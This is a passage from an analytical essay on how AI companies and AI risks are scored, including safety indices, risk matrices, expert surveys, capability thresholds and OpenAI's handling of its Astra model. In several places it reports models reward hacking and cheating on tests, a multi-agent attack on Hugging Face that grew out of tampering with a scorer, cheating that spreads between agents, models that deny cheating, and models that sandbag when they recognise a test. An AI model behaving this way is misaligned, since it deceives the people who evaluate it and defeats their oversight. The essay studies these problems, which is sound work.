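| OpenAI | 2 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Z.ai | 5 | Between 16.6% and 44.1% | – |
| xAI | 7 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |

If we judge each company by its best model, the two orders match except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five companies are at least this close to the index's order, so a random order would be this close about 4% of the time.

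That would be reasonable evidence if someone had fixed the comparison in advance, but the result depends on which model represents Google DeepMind. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of Gemini 4 Neon, the company drops from third to last, the rank correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and a match at least that good would happen by chance 18% of the time. The order also depends on the benchmark. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

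The rates are uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly the whole gap between the rates for GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Earlier tests ranked the two leading companies in the opposite order. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models on cybersecurity tasks, against 7.8% and 9.1% for two from Anthropic. Those models were older, so the reversal could reflect real progress at OpenAI, but the kind of task also matters. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a programming test.

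A single grade for a company hides the differences between its models. Suppose Google's customers gave 90% of their tasks to Gemini 4 Neon and 10% to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The overall cheating rate would be 13.5%, and nearly half of the cheating would come from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's score should therefore weight models by use if it is meant to predict ordinary incidents. For catastrophes, the most dangerous model the company runs may matter more than any average, even if the company uses that model only internally and no outside tracker covers it.

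### What other tests leave out

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a different measure in the same week. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines five sets of test questions, including harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Counting answers to harmless requests keeps a model that refuses everything from getting top marks.

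As with the invented companies, the score depends on the type of mean. If refusals of harmful requests counted double in an arithmetic mean, a model that refused every request would score 67%, compared with 85% for a model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones. A geometric mean would give the first model a zero.

The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves deception, harmful use of software tools and theft of the model to future versions. A model that refuses every request for a weapon could score well and still escape from a test environment. The index's scores therefore provide evidence about misuse by people but very little about loss of control.

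FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it would cost an attacker to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards against misuse. The non-profit ran the same attacks on four leading models, and the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack, while those from Google DeepMind and xAI did not. This again agrees with the AI Safety Index, which ranks Anthropic and OpenAI highest of the four, but two companies picked at random would match the index's top two one time in six. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because it tried only some of the attacks that exist.

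FAR.AI also points out that attackers can try another model when one refuses, so public safety depends largely on the weakest models available. If so, a ranking of companies doesn't measure the total risk from misuse. Raising the worst company could improve public safety a lot, while moving the best from 95% to 99% would do almost nothing.

Cheating rates are more directly linked to loss of control. METR found that the Hugging Face attack grew out of the agents' attempts to fool or tamper with the program that scored them, which is reward hacking on a large scale. Faisal adds that Anthropic's research found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

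But that attack involved hundreds of agents working together, and rates measured on single agents may be a poor guide to how groups behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Two models with the same low rate alone could therefore behave very differently in a team if one is more easily influenced by its teammates.

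Cheating is also hard to count. Testers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, but this counts only the planted loopholes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models, when asked, did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

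### Nine companies are too few

A study of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index has nine cases, because each company has one safety score. Thousands of incidents or test runs make each company's rate more precise, but they don't add cases. With nine cases, a correlation between the score and the criterion must exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With five it must exceed 0.88, and with four 0.95.

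Real correlations are likely to be lower than that, since the best cross-validated figure in Dawes's table for predictions about people was 0.57. A researcher would need about 47 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, whereas the health index covered 195 countries.

Following the same companies over time helps somewhat. If one company's grade rises and its next models cheat less, while another's grade falls and its next models cheat more, differences between the companies such as size or nationality can't easily explain the pattern. The index has had only four editions, so there is little data for this comparison yet.

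The comparison with tests is also partly circular, because one of the AI Safety Index's six domains, current harms, already includes results from several safety benchmarks. A researcher should drop that domain before comparing the rest of the index with how models behave. Dropping it would put xAI above Z.ai on the letter grades, even though xAI has the higher cheating rate.

The health index also shows why researchers should choose the criterion before they see the results. Someone could have supported almost any verdict on the index by varying the date, the type of death count and the adjustments. For AI, researchers could specify in advance the companies, the models that represent them, the tests, and the adjustments for capability and use. The result would still be weak with so few companies, but nobody could have picked it from many alternatives.

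### Scoring without a criterion

Dawes was willing to score applicants for "professional self-actualization" without any such test, because he expected it to rise with intelligence, past accomplishments and the "ability to snow one's colleagues". An applicant's test score, college grades and letters of recommendation give a rough measure of each. The admissions committee has to combine these measures somehow, so adding them up only has to work better than members combining them in their heads.

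There is also some mathematics on Dawes's side. From a footnote in his paper we can work out how an equal-weight sum of k standardised indicators relates to any criterion at all, including one that nobody can measure:

validity of the sum = average validity of the indicators × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)),

where r is the average correlation between the indicators. The square root is never below 1. So if the indicators point in the right direction on average, the sum predicts the unseen outcome at least as well as a typical indicator does. With three uncorrelated indicators it does 73% better.

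The formula also shows that this guarantees little for the AI Safety Index. The average correlation between its six domains is 0.85, which makes the square root 1.07. If the domains were standardised, adding all six would predict catastrophe only 7% better than a typical domain alone. The total would have zero validity if the domains' average validity were zero, which could happen if they mostly measure openness and openness is unrelated to catastrophe.

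Without a criterion, the builder of an AI scorecard can still say that it applies the same rule to every company, that anyone can check the arithmetic, and that one company beats another on every indicator. But the builder can't say how accurate the ranking is, or that the scorecard is better than a rival with different indicators.

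## Can a scorecard rank the risks themselves?

For risks, unlike companies, we know in advance how to combine the parts of a score. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four systemic risks, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A regulator can compare them by multiplying the chance of each by the harm it would do. This gives the expected loss, the average harm if the same situation arose many times.

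### Why adding points misleads

Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and would kill 100 people, while an AI-assisted biological attack has a 0.1% chance and would kill a million. (These figures are invented.) The expected deaths are 10 for the cyberattack and 1,000 for the biological attack, so the biological attack is the larger risk by a factor of 100.

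Many organisations instead give each risk one to five points for likelihood and one to five for severity, using a table like this one:

| Points | Chance in five years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01% | Under 10 |
| 2 | 0.01% to 1% | 10 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| 4 | 5% to 50% | 100,000 to 10 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over 10 million |

The cyberattack gets 4 + 2 points and the biological attack 2 + 4, so they tie at six. Multiplying the points doesn't break the tie, because both products are eight. If the chance of the cyberattack rose to 60%, it would get seven points and rank first, although its expected loss would be only 60 deaths.

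A point represents a different size of increase in each column. Between these two risks, two extra points for likelihood mean the risk is 100 times as likely, while two extra points for severity mean 10,000 times as many deaths.

Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(expected loss) = log(probability) + log(deaths).

In base 10, the cyberattack scores −1 + 2 = 1 and the biological attack scores −3 + 6 = 3. These are the logarithms of 10 and 1,000, so the order is right and the gap of two means a factor of 100. Equal weights were an approximation that happened to work well in Dawes's studies, but here they are exact, so justifying them doesn't require a record of past catastrophes.

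Scoring companies with equal weights required standardising, but standardising would distort a ranking of risks. Suppose the logarithm of likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.5 across a list of risks, and the logarithm of severity, measured in deaths, has a standard deviation of 2. Dividing each logarithm by its standard deviation would make a tenfold change in likelihood count four times as much as a tenfold change in deaths.

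The weights should be equal only if the goal is to rank risks by expected loss. A regulator who thinks one disaster that kills a million people is worse than a thousand disasters that kill a thousand people each would give severity more weight.

### Estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten

The logarithms are exact only if the probabilities and death tolls are right. Suppose each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, so that the error in its base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. Comparing two risks takes four estimates, a probability and a death toll for each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the error in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √4, or 2. Two risks that differ by a factor of 100 would then be ranked in the wrong order 16% of the time, and two that differ by a factor of three 41% of the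 time, close to the 50% expected from chance.

Best guesses also tend to understate the most uncertain risks. If an analyst thinks the chance of the biological attack is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the middle value gives an expected loss of 1,000 deaths. But the average is 0.37%, which gives 3,700. The analyst should therefore average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Otherwise a well-understood risk can outrank a poorly understood one that has a larger expected loss.

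### Risk matrices and their defenders

A risk matrix is a points table drawn as a grid, with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating such as "low" or "high" in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had helped spread these grids to fields as different as terrorism and highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

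Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, partly because very different risks can land in the same cell. Matrices can also be "worse than useless", meaning worse than a random ranking, when more likely risks tend to be less severe.

For example, suppose likelihood and severity are each measured from 0 to 1, each scale is split in half, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is in the lower half of both scales, so the matrix rates it low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is in the upper half for likelihood, so the matrix rates it medium. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.14 for the first risk and 0.035 for the second, so the low-rated risk is four times as large. In this example, every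 low-rated risk is larger than every medium-rated one.

AI risks probably have this pattern. Fraud is common and each case does limited harm, whereas a permanent loss of control would do extreme harm but has never happened. Bands that each cover a factor of ten would avoid the problem in the example, but two risks in the same cell could still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

People also use the scales unevenly. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. It also cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po showing that people understand verbal labels very differently even when they have guidance defining them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems of this kind and recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative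 methods.

Defenders mostly value matrices for helping people present and discuss risks, rather than for the ranking. Talbot (2018), who writes for risk managers, argues that matrices keep a workshop on track, present complicated information simply and start a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also points out that Cox wanted people to use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", rather than abolish them, and that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example.

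That is a fair defence of the workshop, but it gives no reason to trust the ranking the workshop produces. The participants could have the same discussion about a probability and a number of deaths, which would give them figures they could multiply.

### What experts put first

The most detailed recent ranking comes from the team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of documented AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

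For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on what they expected by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the averages for the five risks with the highest severity scores.

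| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an unsafe race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

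These risks have almost identical severity scores but different chances of catastrophe. This is the points problem again, because the average counts the step from level 4 to level 5 the same as the step from level 1 to level 2, even though most levels cover losses about 100 times as large as the level below. If a level 4 harm costs $1 billion on average and a level 5 harm costs $1 trillion, more than 99% of the expected loss from each of these risks comes from level 5. Dangerous capabilities would then have an expected loss 1.7 times that of false information, although its severity score is only 1.5% higher.

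Ranking by the chance of catastrophe is therefore closer to ranking by expected loss, and it changes the list. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the results this way, which moved power centralisation up to third. Misalignment isn't among the five risks with the highest severity scores, but its chance of catastrophe was about 17%, well above that of false information.

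Even this ranking leaves out how bad the catastrophes would be. Level 5 covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction, which would kill about eight billion people. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask where in that range each risk would fall. If a typical catastrophe from misalignment killed ten times as many people as one from weapons, misalignment would be the larger risk by far, despite its lower probability.

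The levels also combine ten kinds of harm, which requires an exchange rate between them. At the bottom of level 5, a million deaths count the same as $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. At the bottom of level 4, 100 casualties count the same as $100 million, or $1 million each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent, and that small changes in wording could shift individual risks.

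The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of experts, not how close the experts are to the truth. If we treat the answers for different risks as independent, only the top two chances of catastrophe, 21.5% and 21.0%, are clearly higher than the 12.8% for false information. The other gaps in the table could easily be due to chance. The figures are also plain averages, so a few very worried experts can pull them upwards, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

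Each expert rated only the risks within their own expertise, so each risk had a different group of raters, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. Raters gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe with cost-effective precautions in place, the same as dangerous capabilities. The two risks could be equally likely to cause a catastrophe, or the 34 people who study environmental harm could be unusually worried about their own subject.

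When Saeri and colleagues let every expert choose three top concerns from the whole list, the order changed. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation and large-scale disinformation. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity.

Answers to questions about specific events would be easier to check later. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked some questions of this kind in May and June 2026, including ones about financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that large economies slide into authoritarianism.

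### Multiplying along the path to harm

A quantitative risk model breaks a risk into factors that people can estimate separately and then multiplies them. SaferAI has built such models for nine kinds of cyberattack. One covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. Without help from AI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the yearly loss at

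10 criminal groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million.

The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of success at each step, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. For example, the attackers have a 65% chance of spreading through the company's network and a 90% chance of collecting its data. Each figure has to be the chance that a step works given that the earlier steps worked. If five steps each succeed half the time and are unrelated, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. But if half the groups are skilled and succeed at every step, while the rest fail at every step, the attack succeeds 50% of the time.

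Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each factor, given which tasks it can do on two cybersecurity tests. Nine human experts made estimates for the ransomware model, and a language model playing five different experts made them for all nine risk models. With the AI systems of autumn 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for ransomware was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With a system that could do every task in both tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, some more than ten times as large.

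The upper end of the autumn 2025 range is about 200 times the lower end. If two risks each had a range that wide, and their errors were independent and symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, a tenfold difference between their central estimates would give the right order about 84% of the time. Such a model can be used to separate risks of very different sizes, but not risks of similar size.

Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use logarithms to work out how much each contributes to the increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their success rate, losses would rise eightfold, and the success rate would account for two thirds of the increase (the base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6, and that of 8 is about 0.9). Across their nine models, none of the four factors consistently contributed the most.

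Estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time in seven of the nine models. In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, it fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. An estimator's overconfidence can therefore make risk appear to fall. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help to set priorities.

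Cybercrime estimates can at least be checked against records. When Murray and colleagues scaled up their model's ransom payments to cover all the criminals in the business, they got about $600 million a year, compared with a recorded $813 million in 2024. This comparison tests only the estimate without AI, but a badly wrong model could have failed it.

One commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling. Dawes's evidence favours modelling, because the experts in his studies were better at judging the parts than at combining them. But the advantage disappears if the model leaves out an important path to harm that an expert asked directly might have considered.

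The evidence is thinner for the other risks. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) multiplies the chances of success at each step of making a biological weapon and weights the result by expected casualties. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses one formula (frequency × chance of success × harm) for both cyber and biological attacks, but gives no figures for the frequency or harm of biological attacks. SaferAI intends *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to also cover manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control is the hardest case because there are no past attacks from which to estimate a starting rate.

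Companies have published even less. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk without explaining why they chose those over others. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company is concentrating on its largest risks.

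### Splitting one risk in two

The order also depends on how the risks are divided into categories. In the MIT survey, weapons and cyberattacks had a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second highest in the table. If someone split this category into two independent and equally likely risks, each would have an 11% chance, since 1 − 0.89² is about 0.21. Both would then rank below false information, at 12.8%, even though the combined risk would be the same.

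Merging categories has the opposite effect. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The combined chance of catastrophe from those two risks would be about 21.5% if they overlapped completely and 38% if they were independent. In the expert survey, 22.1% named disinformation as a top concern and 21.6% named the loss of a shared reality. A single category covering both would have scored between 22% and 44%, depending on how many experts chose both, and could have overtaken weapons as the most common concern.

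Quantitative models have the same problem. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that if AI makes elite hacking skills widely available, expected yearly damage from worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) would be in the tens of billions of dollars. That is more than 100 times SaferAI's central figure for ransomware. But the ransomware model covers only about ten criminal groups and one size of company, whereas the worm estimate covers all worm attacks.

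Expected losses do have the advantage of adding up. Dividing a risk into parts that don't overlap leaves the total unchanged, though each part ranks lower than the whole did. A government can avoid much of the problem by ranking the measures it could pay for instead of the risks. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of 300 deaths, and another has an expected loss of 1,000 but is listed as ten separate risks of 100 each. The first risk tops the list, and eliminating it would save 300 lives. A safeguard that halved all ten of the others would save 500, however anyone divided them up.

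Some safeguards can reduce several risks at once, because a single AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how far a general package of precautions would reduce each risk, but not what individual measures would achieve or cost. The experts estimated that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by ten percentage points. This was as large a reduction as for dangerous capabilities and larger than for weapons, although the experts gave both of those risks a higher chance of catastrophe without the package.

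## Can points be added up to decide that a model is dangerous?

A government can use a ranking to choose which risk to deal with first, but a company about to release a model needs to know whether that model is dangerous. A ranking can't show this, because it has a top and a bottom even if all the models in it are harmless or all are dangerous. Standardising the scores makes this worse, because it sets the average total to zero whatever the models can do. If every model improved by the same amount on every test, their standardised totals wouldn't change, even though all of them might have become dangerous.

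A dangerous-capability threshold therefore has to refer to something outside the group of models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing such harm, and Critical capability if it could create a new way "with no ready precedent".

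### Chains of steps

Suppose a harmful project takes five steps. Testers estimate the chance that a user completes each step with a model's help, given that the earlier ones worked. An invented model, Elm, has chances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another, Fir, has 0.6 on every step. If we add these chances up as points, Elm scores 4 and Fir scores 3. But the chance of finishing the project is the product of the five chances, which is zero for Elm and 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, for Fir.

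| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | 4 | 3 |
| Chance of finishing, one try at each step | 0 | 0.08 |
| Chance of finishing, three independent tries at each step | 0 | 0.72 |
| Chance of finishing, one try, with a user who can do the last step 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Extra tries help Fir a lot but don't help Elm at all. The order reverses in the last row because the user supplies the one step that Elm can't do. Elm is harmless when a novice uses it but very dangerous when the user has the right skill, so testers can't judge how dangerous a model is without deciding who might use it.

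The worst-item rule does better than the sum here, because no one can finish a project more often than they can complete its hardest step. It still overstates the danger from Fir, whose worst item is 0.6. It also understates the danger from Elm unless the testers count what the user can do.

Often there are several routes to the same harm, and an attacker can choose the easiest. Suppose there are two routes with two steps each. A model that masters both steps of one route scores two points and can cause the harm. A model that masters one step of each route also scores two points, but it can't finish either. A better formula than the sum is

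chance of success = the highest, over all routes, of the product of the step chances,

where each step chance is the better of what the model and the user can manage.

The sum is still somewhat useful for comparing many models. If the chances of completing each of the five steps were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their sum would correlate at 0.72 with the chance of completing all five, which is higher than any figure for predictions about people in Dawes's table. But a company deciding whether to release Elm can't rely on how well the sum works on average across other models.

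The companies' own thresholds reflect parts of this logic. Google defines its critical capability levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to cause severe harm, so a model that lacks one of them is below the level. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the scarce specialists who are now the main barrier.

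### How three companies decide

None of the three companies decides by adding up points. OpenAI comes closest to using a score. Before release, its staff run automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, they have already set an "indicative threshold", a result suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or experts who try to draw out the dangerous behaviour.

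The finding reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

Google runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds that a model should reach before it becomes capable enough to hit a critical level. After an alert, internal and external experts help the company assess how close the model is to that level. An unnamed "governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If it judges that a model which triggered an alert is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the threshold was too sensitive, but a company could also use this power to avoid an alert that might delay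 a launch.

Anthropic relies most on written argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability level with required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which its experts weigh test results, safeguards and other evidence for each threat. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and what to do next. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

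Several of these thresholds concern uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a person. The most direct way to measure uplift is a human trial, in which some people attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous task with the model and others attempt it without. The companies use different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is a world with only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last.

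A small human trial can easily leave a company unable either to show that a capability exists or to rule it out. Suppose two of 20 people succeed at a task with the model and none of 20 succeed without it. If the model made no difference, both successes would still fall in the model group about one time in four. If none of the 20 people with the model succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound).

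### A capability OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI faced that situation with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Earlier models had reached only High.

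Without waiting for a final finding, the company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the model's protection against theft, monitored all its work as an agent for risky actions, and paused any internal use that didn't yet meet the new rules.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That incident did not involve Astra, so it is hard to tell how much of the added computing and delay came from each response.

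The final finding came on 1 September, 25 days after the warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. This score did little to show whether Astra had reached the threshold, because the model might have seen the answers in training and because the threshold concerns flaws nobody has found yet. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts had the model look for flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

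OpenAI still had to judge whether this evidence met the threshold, which refers to "many" well-protected critical systems. The company's published examples from the expert assessments cover one browser and one operating system. It decided that these results, together with the other tests, were enough. A strict reading of the threshold might have kept Astra below it for longer, with weaker safeguards.

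Although the model crossed the threshold, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough and released it on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In one set of tests with known tricks for getting round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. This average has the same weakness as a sum of points, because an attacker can keep using whichever trick works. In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses separate filters, monitoring and limits on who gets the most advanced abilities.

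### How likely is likely enough?

OpenAI's decision to act before it was sure makes sense if we compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. A false alarm means paying for safeguards that a harmless model didn't need. A miss means leaving a dangerous model without them. On average,

- acting costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm
- not acting costs p × C_miss

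Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false alarm, which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm. At a probability of 5%, acting then causes 0.95 units on average and not acting causes 4.95. At 0.5%, acting causes 0.995 and not acting 0.495, so the company should go ahead without the extra safeguards. Waiting until the model is more likely than not to be dangerous would mean using a cut-off of 50% instead of 1%.

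The cut-off depends on whose losses count. The company bears the losses from a false alarm, but other people bear most of the losses from a miss. A company that counted only a tenth of the losses from a miss would wait until the probability that the model is dangerous reached 9%.

The formula also assumes that the safeguards prevent all the harm. Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100 units, and using the safeguards would cause a loss of 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous, which gives the same 1% cut-off. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the cut-off would rise to 2%. Weak safeguards are less worth using, but the model is just as dangerous, so their weakness is a reason to build better ones or delay the model.

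A point total can't go into this formula, because the formula needs a probability. Suppose 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones score above 30 points on some scorecard. The probability that a model scoring above 30 is dangerous still depends on how likely it was to be dangerous before the test.

| Probability before the test | After a score above 30 | After a score of 30 or below |
|---|---|---|
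| 0.1% (a small, old model) | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% (a large step beyond earlier models) | 69% | 2.7% |

With a cut-off of 1%, the company should protect the most advanced model even if it scores below 30, and should not protect the small model even if it scores above 30. A rule that treats 30 points as dangerous would give the wrong decision in both cases.

The 90% and 10% would have to come from a record of models whose abilities are known. Such a record is easier to build than a record of catastrophes, because experts can often find out within weeks whether a model has a capability, as they did with Astra. A company could build one by recording each model's point total alongside the findings of the deeper investigation. But Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and one positive case is far too few to turn points into probabilities.

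### What a simple total can do

Points are more useful for clearing a model than for showing that it is dangerous. The geometric mean of a set of numbers is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so with five steps

total points ≥ 5 × (chance of finishing)^(1/5).

For a 1% chance of finishing, the right-hand side is 5 × 0.398, or 1.99, so any model scoring less than 1.99 has less than a 1% chance of completing the project on its own, no matter how its points are spread over the steps. Elm and Fir both score well above that, so both would get deeper tests. There, the experts could find Elm's gap and ask who might fill it.

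The limit must be lower if users can help. If a user is certain to complete one of the steps, a model needs only 1.26 points across the other four to have a 1% chance of completing them all. Each additional route needs a separate total.

A low total is also reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full abilities. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, gives them the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on drawing out a model's full abilities in only seven of the twelve policies it compared. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately underperform.

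Simple totals also suit early warning because a false alarm at this stage costs little. If an expert investigation costs a twentieth as much as unnecessary safeguards, the cut-off for starting one falls from 1% to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Most alarms should then turn out to be false. OpenAI justifies this kind of triage on practical grounds, saying it now releases models so often that it needs automated tests to keep up, with periodic in-depth evaluations to check them.

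The alarm must also go off before a model becomes dangerous. If totals typically rise by half a point between assessments, an alarm for a danger level of 1.99 should be set at 1.49 or below. Anthropic's policy once called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science couldn't yet support a precise number.

Totals also make evaluators more consistent. Two teams that run the same tests and add up the results the same way should get nearly the same answer, whereas two panels using holistic judgement may not. By setting the alarm in advance, a company also records what it considered worrying before it had a launch date to meet. The panel can still overrule the alarm, but it then has a specific decision to explain.

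A rule can be just as simple without weights or adding up points. For example, testers could investigate any model if it and a plausible user could together complete every step of at least one route. This rule would flag Fir regardless of the user, but would flag Elm only if the user could supply the missing step.

### Thresholds without numbers

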